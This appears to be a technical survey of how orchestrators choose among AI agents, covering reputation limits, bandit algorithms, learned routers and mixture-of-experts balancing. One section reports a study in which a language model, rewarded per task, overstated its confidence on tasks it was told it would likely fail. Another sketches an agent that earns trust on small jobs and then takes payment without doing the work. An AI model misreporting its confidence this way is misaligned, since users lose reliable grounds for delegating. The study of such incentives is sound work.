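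If honest participants have extended a total of $20 of trust to a dishonest group, honest buyers can have no more than $20 at risk with that group at any time, even if it creates thousands of accounts that praise one another. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts, losses stayed within this limit. A new seller can get a small amount of initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee of the same size, which lets honest newcomers join and makes fake ones expensive.

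However, this limits losses without showing which agent is best. A mediocre agent with satisfied customers gains trust just as a good one does. A dishonest agent can do ten $5 jobs well, earn $50 of trust from the buyer, and then take $50 for a job it never does. Approving a typical payment also costs 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, which is reasonable for a $50 job but not for one that costs a few cents.

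### Agents that misstate their confidence

An orchestrator that has few results so far may ask agents how likely they are to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee each time a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and sees how well the agent did only if she delegates.

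Suppose success is worth $10 to the user, doing the task herself takes effort she values at $4, and the agent charges $1. She gains $6 by doing it herself and $10 × p − $1 by delegating, where p is the agent's chance of success. She should delegate when p is above 70%. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half. An honest agent would report high confidence only on the first half, and she would delegate exactly those tasks.

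A dishonest agent would report high confidence on every task but succeed only 60% of the time. If the user can't tell honest and dishonest agents apart, she should trust a report of high confidence only if at least half of agents are honest. If fewer are, she should ignore all such reports, so honest agents also lose work they would do well.

Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a two-round version of the game, honest reporting is never a stable outcome when the reports affect the agent's earnings. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. Sometimes the agent gains by understating its confidence instead. If it expects to fail and reports low confidence, the user may do the task herself and never see it fail.

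They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also exaggerated its chances on real tasks, where it had to estimate them itself. By their calculation, this behaviour would eliminate 68% of what users could gain from delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if users knew exactly how the model misreported, because its reports are no longer a good guide to which tasks it can do.

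A reward for getting work is enough to make agents exaggerate, even without social motives. Agents that charge for each task have such a reward, but an orchestrator's own agents usually do not, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could unintentionally create a similar incentive, but their experiment gave the model its incentive directly. An orchestrator with a private record can compare an agent's stated confidence with its results, but only on subtasks it delegates to that agent. If an agent understates its confidence to avoid a visible failure and is not given the subtask, there is no result to compare.

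## What bandit and expert-advice algorithms guarantee

Besides an agent's stated confidence, an orchestrator can get advice from a public leaderboard, a judge model or a memory of past jobs. These sources may recommend different agents, and any of them may favour an overrated one. Since the 1990s, researchers have developed algorithms that learn from results which advice to follow. Some have a proven limit on their expected regret, which holds even if the agents' success rates change unpredictably.

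To apply these algorithms, a developer treats each agent as an option in a bandit game and each subtask as one choice. An adviser is anything that recommends agents, by naming one or by giving each a probability. In the formulas below, there are T subtasks, K agents and N advisers. The regret limits compare the orchestrator with the single agent or adviser that performed best over the whole run, not with the best agent for each subtask, which is a much harder standard.

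### Learning from every agent's result

The easiest case is full feedback. An algorithm called Hedge gives every agent a weight of 1 at the start and picks agents at random in proportion to their weights. After each subtask, it updates all the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η)^cost

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and η, a number between 0 and ½, sets how fast the weights fall. With η at 0.1, each failure lowers an agent's weight by 10%. If three agents start with equal weights and only agent C fails, its chance of getting the next subtask drops from 33.3% to 31.0%.

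The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that, with a suitable η, Hedge's expected regret is less than 2.83 × √(T ln K). With ten agents and 1,000 subtasks, this bound is 136 successes, or 13.6 percentage points per subtask. With 100,000 subtasks, it is 1,357 successes, or 1.4 points. An orchestrator can also use Hedge to choose among advisers, in which case N replaces K in the bound.

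### Learning from only the chosen agent

Most orchestrators have only partial feedback, so they cannot update every agent's weight this way. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted Hedge to this situation. Their algorithm EXP3 sets each agent's chance of getting a subtask as follows:

chance = (1 − γ) × agent's share of the total weight + γ / K

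Here γ is the fraction of subtasks that EXP3 assigns completely at random. If the chosen agent earns a reward, EXP3 divides that reward by the agent's chance of being chosen, which is its propensity. The other agents get a counted reward of 0. Then:

new weight = old weight × e^(γ × counted reward / K)

Dividing an agent's reward by its chance of being chosen makes up for the results the orchestrator doesn't see. If agent B has a 35% chance of being chosen, its success counts as 1 / 0.35, or 2.86. Over many repetitions, its counted reward averages 0.35 × 2.86 + 0.65 × 0 = 1, the reward it would have received with full feedback. Developers can use the same correction to judge past routing decisions.

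The random assignments prevent lock-out. They also limit how large a counted reward can get, since no agent's chance falls below γ / K.

EXP3's expected regret is at most 2.63 × √(TK ln K). With ten agents and 1,000 subtasks, that limit is 399 successes, about three times Hedge's. Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since for any algorithm some set of success rates produces regret at least on the order of √(TK).

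A regret limit holds only for the kind of feedback it assumes. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of order √T for an orchestrator with Hedge-like weights. The update uses every agent's reward after each task, although the orchestrator assigns the task to only one agent. An orchestrator that runs only the assigned agent would not see the other agents' rewards, so it would need EXP3's correction and would have EXP3's higher regret limit.

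### Combining advisers

EXP4 extends the same idea to advisers. It takes a weighted average of the advisers' probabilities and draws an agent from the result. It then credits each adviser with the counted reward multiplied by the probability that adviser assigned to the chosen agent.

Suppose an orchestrator starts by giving equal weight to a leaderboard and a memory of past jobs, then draws agent B, which succeeds. The learning rate, which multiplies the credit in the update, is 0.1. For simplicity, the orchestrator makes no completely random assignments.

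| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Credit | New share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Memory of past jobs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| Combined | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | | |

B's success counts as 2.86, so the leaderboard gets 0.1 × 2.86 = 0.29 and the memory gets 0.6 × 2.86 = 1.71. Their weights become e^0.029 and e^0.171, or about 46% and 54% of the total. If B had failed, its reward would have been 0 and neither weight would have changed. In the published algorithm the learning rate is γ / K, so a rate of 0.1 with three agents would mean assigning 30% of subtasks at random.

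A single step can give more credit to the worse adviser. Suppose A would also have succeeded and C would have failed. The leaderboard's advice was then worth 0.9 and the memory's 0.8, yet the memory gained more because the orchestrator happened to draw B. If it had drawn A, the leaderboard would have gained 1.6 and the memory 0.4. Averaged over all three possible draws, the leaderboard's credit is exactly 0.9 and the memory's is exactly 0.8.

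EXP4's expected regret against the best adviser is at most 2.63 × √(TK ln N), provided one adviser always gives every agent the same probability. With ten agents and 1,000 subtasks, the limit is 334 successes for five advisers and 564 for a hundred. The limit rises slowly with the number of advisers because each result provides evidence about every adviser that gave the chosen agent some probability. If the orchestrator instead ran EXP3 with the hundred advisers as its options, the limit would be about 1,785, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1,000 over 1,000 subtasks.

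Even a regret bound of 334 over 1,000 subtasks would allow the orchestrator to fall 33 percentage points short of its best adviser. Actual regret may be far lower than this worst case, but the proof alone guarantees little over so few subtasks. Over 100,000 subtasks, the shortfall can be at most 3.3 percentage points.

### How UCB and Thompson sampling return to a neglected agent

Orchestrators can often do better when agents' success rates stay fixed. The bandit rule in the earlier experiments with Gemma and Qwen models was a version of UCB, short for upper confidence bound. A common form gives each agent this score and picks the highest:

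score = average result + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of subtasks so far and n is the number that this agent has attempted. While the orchestrator gives an agent no subtasks, t grows and n does not, so the agent's bonus keeps rising.

If agent A succeeds on its first trial and B fails, a chooser that compares plain averages will never try B again. Under UCB, B gets its second trial on the seventh subtask even if A succeeds every time. By then A has five successes and a score of 1.85 (an average of 1 plus a bonus of 0.85), while B has a score of 1.89 (an average of 0 plus a bonus of 1.89).

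Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes a learner that draws one plausible hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. An orchestrator would draw a plausible success rate for each agent and pick the agent with the highest draw. Suppose it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After A succeeds once and B fails once, B has a one-in-six chance of getting the next subtask. After A has succeeded on 60 of 100 subtasks, B's chance is still about 16%, because B's single failure leaves a success rate above 60% plausible.

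If success rates are fixed, the lowest achievable regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of T. A good algorithm gives a worse agent on the order of ln T subtasks divided by the square of the gap between its success rate and the best agent's. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples that number, although each subtask adds half as much regret.

Arumugam and Griffiths had language models carry out a form of Thompson sampling instead of relying on them to explore well on their own. One model kept a written summary of what it knew and how uncertain it was, a second drew a hypothesis from the summary, and a third acted on that hypothesis. In one test with random outcomes, regret kept growing steadily with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it was comparable to that of standard Thompson sampling. An orchestrator that only has to sample success rates from counts of successes and failures can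 do so exactly with a few lines of ordinary code.

### What exploration costs

Suppose B succeeds on 80% of subtasks and A on 60%. An orchestrator that has identified B as better but still sends A 5% of the subtasks loses an average of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 successes per subtask, or 10 over 1,000 subtasks. In the earlier calculation, an orchestrator that never explored after one trial of each agent locked B out in at least 11.5% of runs. Its expected loss is at least 0.115 × 0.2 = 0.023 successes per subtask, or 23 over 1,000 subtasks.

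But exploration at this rate takes time to correct a mistake. If the orchestrator starts by favouring A, B gets only one subtask in 20. After one failure, B would need at least two or three successes in a row to catch up, so the mistake would last for at least 40 to 60 subtasks. Across a thousand subtasks this adds little to the expected loss, but a job with only 50 subtasks may end before exploration corrects the mistake.

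An orchestrator can also explore less as its record grows. The lecture slides by Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give a version of ε-greedy in which:

ε = 12 / (d² × t)

Here d is a number no larger than the true gap between the best option and the next best. With d at 0.2, the orchestrator would assign the first 300 subtasks at random and would still have a 30% chance of assigning the thousandth at random. Half of the random assignments go to A, so exploration would lose about 66 successes over 1,000 subtasks. That is nearly three times the minimum expected loss from lock-out, and the schedule would start to do better than lock-out only after about 5,000 subtasks.

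The constants in such proofs are conservative, and a developer could probably explore much less. But the guarantee fails if d is larger than the true gap. Cesa-Bianchi warns that ε-greedy is quite sensitive to bad tuning. UCB and Thompson sampling do not need an estimate of the gap.

### Too few subtasks of each kind

These examples assume that all subtasks are alike. If the orchestrator divides 1,000 subtasks evenly into 20 kinds and runs EXP3 separately on each, each run has only 50 subtasks to learn from. With three agents, the regret limit is 34 successes per kind, or 675 in total, compared with 151 for a single run on all 1,000. With a single run, the orchestrator learns faster but cannot learn that different agents suit different kinds of subtask.

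LinUCB describes each choice by a list of numbers called features, such as the length of a request or how closely it matches an agent's description. It predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these features and adds a bonus when it has seen few similar choices. Results on one kind of subtask can then improve its predictions about another. But it assumes that the reward is close to a weighted sum, and the orchestrator still needs enough results to learn the weights.

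*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Continuum AI, shows how many results that can take. Its router used LinUCB to choose among ten models for each question, with 424 features and a separate set of weights for each model. When it learned from scratch with partial feedback on 5,000 questions, each model answered about 500 on average, barely more than the number of weights to learn for that model. The router scored 69.8 on a test that combines accuracy and cost, slightly below the 70.3 scored by always using DeepSeek-chat.

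More exploration raised the score only to 70.7. A version of Thompson sampling sent 73% of questions to one model and effectively used only two, so an algorithm designed to explore can still settle on a few models if its settings make the random draws vary too little. The router that Bao and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard scored 72.1. They had first trained it with full feedback on a separate set of questions, which meant paying for every model's answer to each question.

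### Symphony-Coord

*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses LinUCB to assign the subtasks of a larger job to agents. For each subtask, the system shortlists three agents based on their past success, their recent reliability and how well their descriptions match the subtask. LinUCB then chooses one of the three. The system makes several attempts at each subtask and takes a majority vote among the answers. It rewards valid answers, agreement with the majority, speed and, when it has an answer key, correctness.

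On 100 medical questions, the full system answered 86% correctly. It answered 77% correctly when it kept the same shortlist and division into subtasks but used a fixed choice of agent. A single agent answered 51% correctly. The system therefore achieved most of its improvement over a single agent without LinUCB. The nine-point gain from learning is encouraging, but it amounts to only nine questions, so chance could explain part of it.

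Guan and colleagues prove that LinUCB's regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, but only if the best agent is always on the shortlist. With 20 agents, the agent that did best on a question was missing from the shortlist 19% of the time. This lowered the best available reward by an average of 0.063 per question, or about 63 successes per thousand questions, and LinUCB could not recover that loss by learning. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the agent that did best on a question may have been lucky. Longer shortlists lost less reward, but accuracy was also lower, possibly because those tests used larger pools of agents.

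The features can also make it harder to correct an overrated agent. LinUCB here uses one set of weights for all agents and only six features: a constant, the match with the agent's description, workload, delay, reputation and availability. If an agent's reputation is wrong, the error directly affects its score. The bonus depends on how unusual an agent's features are, not on how often the agent has worked, so results from one agent can shrink the bonus of a similar one that the orchestrator has neglected. Ordinary UCB would try the neglected agent again, but this version may not.

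The system also learned much more about descriptions than about reputations. During training, a measure of its uncertainty about the weight on description match fell by 61%, while the same measure for reputation fell by only 1.5%. By the end, two of the five agents in the medical test received no subtasks. Excluding them may have been right, but it is impossible to tell from their shares of the subtasks.

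### BaRP

BaRP, the router that improved noticeably over the rounds of RouterWorld, learns its choices directly instead of estimating each model's reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, built it as a small neural network that reads a question and the user's preference between quality and cost. It gives each model a probability, draws one and receives:

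reward = weight on quality × quality − weight on cost × cost

Training makes a choice more likely if its reward is above the average for that batch of questions, and less likely if it is below. A further term rewards BaRP for keeping its probabilities spread out, so that it continues to explore. Unlike EXP3 and EXP4, this method has no worst-case regret limit.

Across eight collections of questions, BaRP scored 70.8% at about a seventh of the cost of always using the largest model, GPT-4, which scored 68.5%. Five of those collections also supplied BaRP's training questions. On these five, its lead came almost entirely from Natural Questions, where it scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 29%. Both averaged about 81% on the other four, so BaRP's clearest advantage on familiar kinds of question is its lower cost.

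BaRP's training was also easier than learning during deployment. Wei and colleagues saved every model's answers and showed BaRP only the chosen model's, but they repeated the same questions 100 times. BaRP could therefore try different models on the same question, which an orchestrator handling new subtasks cannot do. In use, BaRP stops exploring and always picks the model with the highest probability, so it would not detect improvement in a model it had stopped choosing.

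BaRP beat LinUCB, 74.3% to 61.7%, in a test that weighted quality and cost equally. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of predicting reward with a weighted sum. But when they replaced the last part of BaRP's own network with a simple weighted sum, it still scored 74.0%. The gap probably comes more from how BaRP learns and from its higher spending than from the form of the last part of its network.

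### When agents change or results arrive late

EXP3's guarantee holds however the agents' success rates change, but its benchmark, the best single agent, may then be too low. Suppose A succeeds on 80% of the first 5,000 subtasks and 40% of the next 5,000, while B does the reverse. Either agent alone would complete 6,000 subtasks, but switching from A to B halfway through would complete 8,000.

Auer and colleagues address this with a variant called EXP3.S. After each subtask, it gives every agent a small share of the total weight, so no agent's weight falls too low to recover. This raises the regret limit in this example from about 310 to 1,760, but EXP3.S still guarantees an average of about 6,240 successes (8,000 − 1,760), compared with about 5,690 for EXP3. With a smaller change or a shorter run, EXP3 could have the higher guarantee.

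Symphony-Coord shows the practical value of continuing to learn. When its tasks switched from medical questions to mathematics, its accuracy rose from 69% on the first hundred problems to 77% on the last hundred, while the accuracy of a version that had stopped learning fell from 69% to 65%. In a simulation in which a strong agent suddenly got worse, the system recovered after 69 steps, and the version without learning never recovered. The simulation counted a call as successful if it finished without an error and in the right format, so it tested whether the system could detect a broken agent, but not whether it could detect one that gives plausible wrong answers.

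Late results are a milder problem. Symphony-Coord records each choice and updates its weights when the result arrives, so until then it may keep using an agent that has already failed. In tests, updating after every ten jobs gave nearly the same accuracy as updating after each one, and accuracy fell gradually with delays of up to 50 jobs.

### When the reward is misleading

Regret bounds apply only to the reward the orchestrator records. If a grader passes so much bad work that an agent with a true success rate of 60% scores higher than one with a true rate of 80%, a low-regret algorithm will eventually prefer the worse agent. Symphony-Coord's reward for agreeing with the majority has this weakness because several agents may make the same mistake. Guan and colleagues acknowledge the risk, limit the size of the reward and suggest adding outside checks, such as tests or human review, which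 require time and money.

The guarantees are also weaker when agents are scored on their team's result. When Symphony-Coord has an answer key, it gives every step the same credit for the final answer, so an agent can get credit for its teammates' work. An orchestrator could instead treat each team as one option, but five agents and three steps make 125 possible teams, and EXP3's regret limit would be nearly nine times as high as for five agents. Grading each step separately is usually more efficient if the orchestrator can do it reliably.

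Regret also counts all failures equally unless the developer changes the reward. Suppose a success counts as 1 and a damaging failure as −10. The rewards then span a range of 11 instead of 1, and the regret limit Auer and colleagues prove becomes 11 times as high. It is safer to try unfamiliar agents on copies of finished subtasks, where mistakes do no harm. But the same work is then done twice, and an agent that does well on the copies may still fail on new work.

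### When the benchmark is poor

Some agents change when the orchestrator chooses them, for example because they learn from practice. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that the best option may then depend on the algorithm's own choices. Suppose A's success rate stays at 70%, while B's starts at 50% but reaches 90% after 50 subtasks. An orchestrator that gives B ten trials will probably go back to A. The orchestrator's measured regret will be low, because the benchmark uses B's success rate during this run, before B had enough practice to reach 90%.

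Giving B a trial of 50 subtasks would reveal the improvement. The trial would result in about 10 fewer successes, which B would make up over the next 50 subtasks. If B did not improve, those 10 successes would be lost, so a long trial makes sense only when there is some reason to expect improvement and many subtasks remain.

The advisers may be poor too. If every leaderboard and judge recommends agents that succeed 55% of the time, EXP4 only guarantees a result close to 55%, even if another agent would succeed on 80%. The developer can fix this by adding, for each agent, an adviser that always recommends it. The guarantee then also holds relative to the best single agent. With ten agents and five original advisers, this raises the regret limit over 1,000 subtasks from 334 to 433, a modest increase. The extra advisers cannot help if every agent in the pool is bad at the work, because low regret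 then means only failing about as often as the best of them.

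## What mixture-of-experts routing shows about self-reinforcing choices

When agents learn from the work they get, an orchestrator's choices can change which agent is best. Researchers have studied this effect most closely inside language models. Many large models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router called a gate picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token (a word or part of a word). Only the chosen experts run, which reduces computation, and during training only they learn from that token.

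### How a gate chooses

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers with up to thousands of experts. Their gate gives each expert a score for the current token, adds some random noise and keeps the few experts with the highest scores. It then gives each of these a weight:

weight of an expert = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over the chosen experts

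The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and the gate keeps the two highest, the first gets a weight of 73%, the second gets 27%, and the other two do not run.

Training adjusts the gate and the chosen experts together to reduce the model's errors in predicting text. If a chosen expert's output helped, the gate learns to give that expert more weight on similar tokens, but it gets no feedback on whether an unchosen expert would have helped more. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) points out that a gate trained without a balancing penalty learns only through the experts it selects, so it has the same partial feedback as most orchestrators.

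### How a small early lead grows

Suppose expert A predicts 12% of tokens correctly at first and expert B 10%, and each could eventually reach 50%. Every thousand tokens an expert trains on closes a tenth of its remaining gap to 50%. If the gate sends the first 10,000 tokens to A because A is ahead, A reaches about 37% while B stays at 10%. If the gate instead splits those tokens equally, A reaches 27.6% and B 26.4%, so A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.2.

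Shazeer and colleagues saw their gates settle on the same few experts in this way, which researchers now call routing collapse. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) explains that collapse starts when a router overestimates one module because of its random starting values or its early success. In the paper's example, the data follow two straight lines, and the router chooses among three modules that can each fit one line. One module starts closer to the data, so the router trains almost nothing else. That module ends up as a compromise between the two lines, although two modules could have fitted one line each.

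The module a router selects most often may currently be the best one available. More accurate scores would not correct the router's over-reliance on it, because a better alternative won't exist until the router sends another module the inputs it needs to train.

### Balancing the load

To prevent collapse, Shazeer and colleagues penalised uneven use of the experts. They added up each expert's weights over a batch of text, called the total its importance, and added this penalty to the model's training error:

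penalty = w × (standard deviation of importance / average importance)²

Here w sets the strength of the penalty. Experts with equal importance can still process very different numbers of tokens, because one may receive a few tokens with large weights while another receives many with small weights. A second penalty therefore evens out the number of tokens each expert receives.

The penalties were tested on a model that sent each token to 4 of 256 experts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

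| Strength of each penalty | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8 | 17.8 times |
| 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 times |
| 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 times |
| 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 times |

If the load were equal, each expert would process about 1.6% of tokens. Without penalties, the busiest expert processed about 28%, and the model did no better than a balanced one with only 32 experts (39.7). Some balancing clearly helped, but making the penalties a hundred times stronger barely changed the model's quality.

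*Switch Transformers* (2021) sends each token to a single expert and uses one simpler penalty:

penalty = α × N × sum over experts of (share of tokens × average gate probability)

N is the number of experts, and α is 0.01. Suppose one of four experts gets 70% of tokens with an average probability of 40%, and each of the others gets 10% with an average probability of 20%. The penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 0.34 = 0.0136, compared with 0.01 for equal use. Training cannot adjust the token counts directly, but it can lower the probabilities, and the penalty pushes the most-used expert's probability down seven times as hard as each other expert's.

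*Switch Transformers* also limits how many tokens each expert can process. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and 25% spare capacity, the limit is 125 per expert, and any further tokens skip the layer.

Experts can also choose the tokens, a method that *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls expert choice. Each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so the load is equal. However, whether an expert picks a token can depend on later tokens, which leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next one. An orchestrator that lets agents pick subtasks from a backlog would not have this problem, because it does not predict later subtasks.

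Wang and colleagues, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, propose adding a bias to each expert's score. The gate picks the experts with the highest sum of score and bias. After each training step, it updates every bias:

new bias = old bias + u, if the expert had less than the average load
new bias = old bias − u, if it had more

With u at 0.001, an idle expert that scores 0.55 would catch up with a busy one that scores 0.60 after about 25 steps. The bias affects only which experts run. The gate weights their outputs by the original scores, so being busy doesn't reduce an expert's contribution when it runs. An orchestrator could similarly keep an agent's reputation score separate from any bonus that gets the agent more work.

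In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's load exceeded an equal share by 72% with a balancing penalty, but by only 4% with this rule. Quality improved much less, with perplexity falling by under 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50. A model three times as large improved by a similar amount.

### What recent models use and what balance costs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large model that combines this bias rule with a very small penalty for imbalance within a single piece of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar combination, but Beam's bias steps shrink later in training so that unusual batches do not disturb settled routing. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that the Kimi team's 2026 method calculates the biases from the distribution of scores, so developers don't have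 to choose a step size.

Penalties remain common. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls them the dominant method, although its examples date from 2025 or earlier. The bias rule doesn't always balance the load well, either. In experiments for *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), imbalance under that rule rose sharply as the researchers added experts.

Strict balancing can prevent experts from specialising. If a small batch contains only Python code, a rule that balances every batch has to spread the code across all the experts, so none can specialise in Python. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this by balancing over a much larger batch, where code and other text can go to different experts. The biases in DeepSeek-V3 also respond to the load over a whole batch.

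*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts with perfectly balanced loads can still be highly specialised, though it does not prove that training will find such an arrangement. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a stronger penalty can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialisation. Together with the small differences in the table above, this suggests that the harm from balancing depends more on how it is done than on whether the final load is even.

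### What causes collapse

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, studied collapse in models that forecast data such as temperatures and electricity use. They attached five small output networks to an existing forecasting model as experts. The standard router chooses among them using the model's internal representation of the data. But the model first rescales each stretch of data to remove its average and spread, so the router may be unable to distinguish a calm period from a volatile one.

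Entropy measures how widely each router spread its choices. It is 0 if the router always picks the same expert and 1.61 if it uses all five equally. When some of the forecasting model's own layers were trained along with the experts, the standard router's entropy fell to zero in 7 of 12 settings and stayed below 0.55 in the rest.

To explain this, they analysed two experts that share earlier layers. If p is the router's weight on expert 1:

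total error = p × error of expert 1 + (1 − p) × error of expert 2

Training changes the shared layers to reduce each expert's error, in proportion to the expert's weight. The favoured expert therefore improves faster, and the router gives it still more weight. The shared layers also change in a way that moves p towards the expert with the lower error. The strength of this extra push is proportional to:

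(error of expert 1 − error of expert 2) × p × (1 − p)

If the router takes the raw data as input instead, p no longer depends on the shared layers and the extra push disappears. Phan and colleagues argue that this breaks the loop. But their proof that the loop exists omits the term for that push, treating it as too small to matter early in training. Even without that term, the favoured expert still has more influence on the shared layers. The algebra therefore does not prove that raw routing prevents collapse, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

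Giving the standard router the raw data, without changing anything else about it, raised its entropy to between 1.41 and 1.57 in all 12 settings and cut forecasting error by 41% to 88%. Phan and colleagues' own raw-data router had 26% to 79% less error than the best single output network.

Raw data could help by removing the feedback or by restoring the missing information. Other tests suggest that restoring the information matters more. Freezing the forecasting model made feedback through its layers impossible, but the standard router's average entropy was still only 0.49 to 0.63 on three datasets. Turning off the rescaling while leaving the feedback in place raised entropy to between 0.66 and 1.32. Feedback probably turned a partial collapse into a complete one.

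Spreading the work widely was not enough either. When the raw-data router received rescaled data, it still spread work widely, as measured by entropy, but its error rose by 60% to 88%. Phan and colleagues also tried 12 versions of standard remedies, including balancing penalties and expert choice, in 720 runs. The best reduced error by only 10.9%, and a very strong balancing penalty increased it by 68%. This suggests that giving neglected agents more work will help little if the orchestrator can't tell which subtasks suit them.

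These experiments are better evidence about routing than about forecasting, since a simple linear model trained separately on each dataset had less error than the raw-data router on the three main datasets. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the shared layers would not prevent collapse if one expert were better on every input, because the router would still learn, correctly, to send everything to that expert. They avoided this by giving the five experts different designs, so that each could be better on some of the data.

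### When a false reputation becomes true

Many agents are frozen, meaning their model, instructions and tools do not change as they complete subtasks. A frozen agent does not improve with more work, so sound grading eventually corrects an inflated score.

An agent can also learn from its work by keeping notes, saving useful programs as skills, or fine-tuning its model on past results. Its reputation can then become self-fulfilling. Suppose agent A has succeeded on 80 of 100 subtasks, but its true success rate is 60%. Agent B's recorded and true rates are both 70%. Each subtask closes 1% of the gap between an agent's current true success rate and the highest rate it can reach, which is 90% for A and 95% for B.

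The orchestrator picks A. With average luck, A's recorded rate falls to about 75% and then rises again, so it never drops to B's 70%. After 110 subtasks, A's true success rate has reached 80%, and its original score has become accurate. B is still at 70%, but it would have reached about 87% if it had received those subtasks instead.

A test at this point would correctly show that A is better. Switching to B would lower results at first. B would need about 110 subtasks to match A and about 280 to make up for the early losses.

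The length of A's record strongly affects when the orchestrator switches to B. If A had started with 8 successes in 10 subtasks, its recorded success rate would have fallen below B's after about 12 more subtasks, and the orchestrator would have switched while B was still the better agent.

Real agents may learn much more slowly than in this example, or learn the wrong things. Lampinen found that agents can apply a lesson from minor chores to high-stakes tasks where it does harm. An agent that learns this way could get worse with more work, which would make its good reputation less accurate.

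### An orchestrator that learns while its agents do not

Puppeteer, which Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, falls between these cases. Its agents' models are frozen, but its orchestrator learns which agent to call at each step of a job. When the job ends, the orchestrator receives:

final reward = quality of the answer − 0.1 × cost of computation

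Each earlier choice gets 99% of the next step's reward, minus a penalty for the computing it uses. Training then makes choices with high rewards more likely. As in Symphony-Coord, all the choices in a job share credit for the job's answer.

With a pool of large models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B, training raised Puppeteer's average score on four sets of tasks from 0.689 to 0.773. With small models, training raised the average only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the scores on two of the four sets fell. As training went on, Puppeteer gave more of the work to a few "hub" agents, especially in the pool of large models.

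The orchestrator probably became better at using the hub agents because it learned when to call each one and which others to combine it with, although the agents' own models did not improve with practice. A neglected agent could be as capable as a hub agent but less useful, because the orchestrator had not learned how to use it.

This kind of training is also slow to correct an early mistake. In a simple version with two agents, where p is the chance of choosing B, the orchestrator's preference for B changes on average in proportion to:

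p × (1 − p) × (B's success rate − A's success rate)

When p is 50%, the first two factors, p and 1 − p, multiply to 0.25. When p is 1%, they multiply to about 0.01, so the orchestrator is about 25 times slower to learn that B is better. The same product appears in the analysis by Phan and colleagues. A router that strongly favours one option learns little from each choice, even if that option never improves.

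Dang and colleagues did not test whether the neglected agents would have done as well as the hubs on the same jobs, so it is unclear whether concentrating the work was right. They also kept large and small models in separate pools, partly so that strong models would not overshadow weak ones. This made the comparisons fairer, but the experiments therefore do not show whether Puppeteer would select a good small agent from a pool that included large ones.

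### Equal work or a minimum share

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for balancing experts, preventing collapse and keeping any one machine from delaying the rest. Experts usually start with the same design, so an expert that never gets tokens is wasted capacity. Agents, by contrast, start with different models and tools, and an idle agent usually costs little or nothing.

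Equal work is therefore a poor target for an orchestrator. If frozen agents A and B succeed on 60% and 80% of subtasks, dividing 100 subtasks equally produces 70 successes, while giving them all to B would produce 80. The bias rule would not account for this loss, because it uses only the amount of work each agent gets. It would keep raising A's bias until A had half the subtasks, even if A failed every one.

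A load rule is more useful if it guarantees each agent a small minimum share. The orchestrator could raise an agent's bias only while that agent has received less than, say, 5% of recent subtasks. Over 1,000 subtasks, each neglected agent would then produce about 50 new results, enough to estimate a success rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. The minimum has to be smaller in a large pool, because with ten agents, 5% each would take 45% of the work from the best one.

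Giving a neglected agent a small share of the subtasks shows what it can do now, but may give it too little practice to show what it could learn to do. In the example with learning agents, receiving 5% of the first 110 subtasks would have raised B's success rate only from 70% to about 71%.

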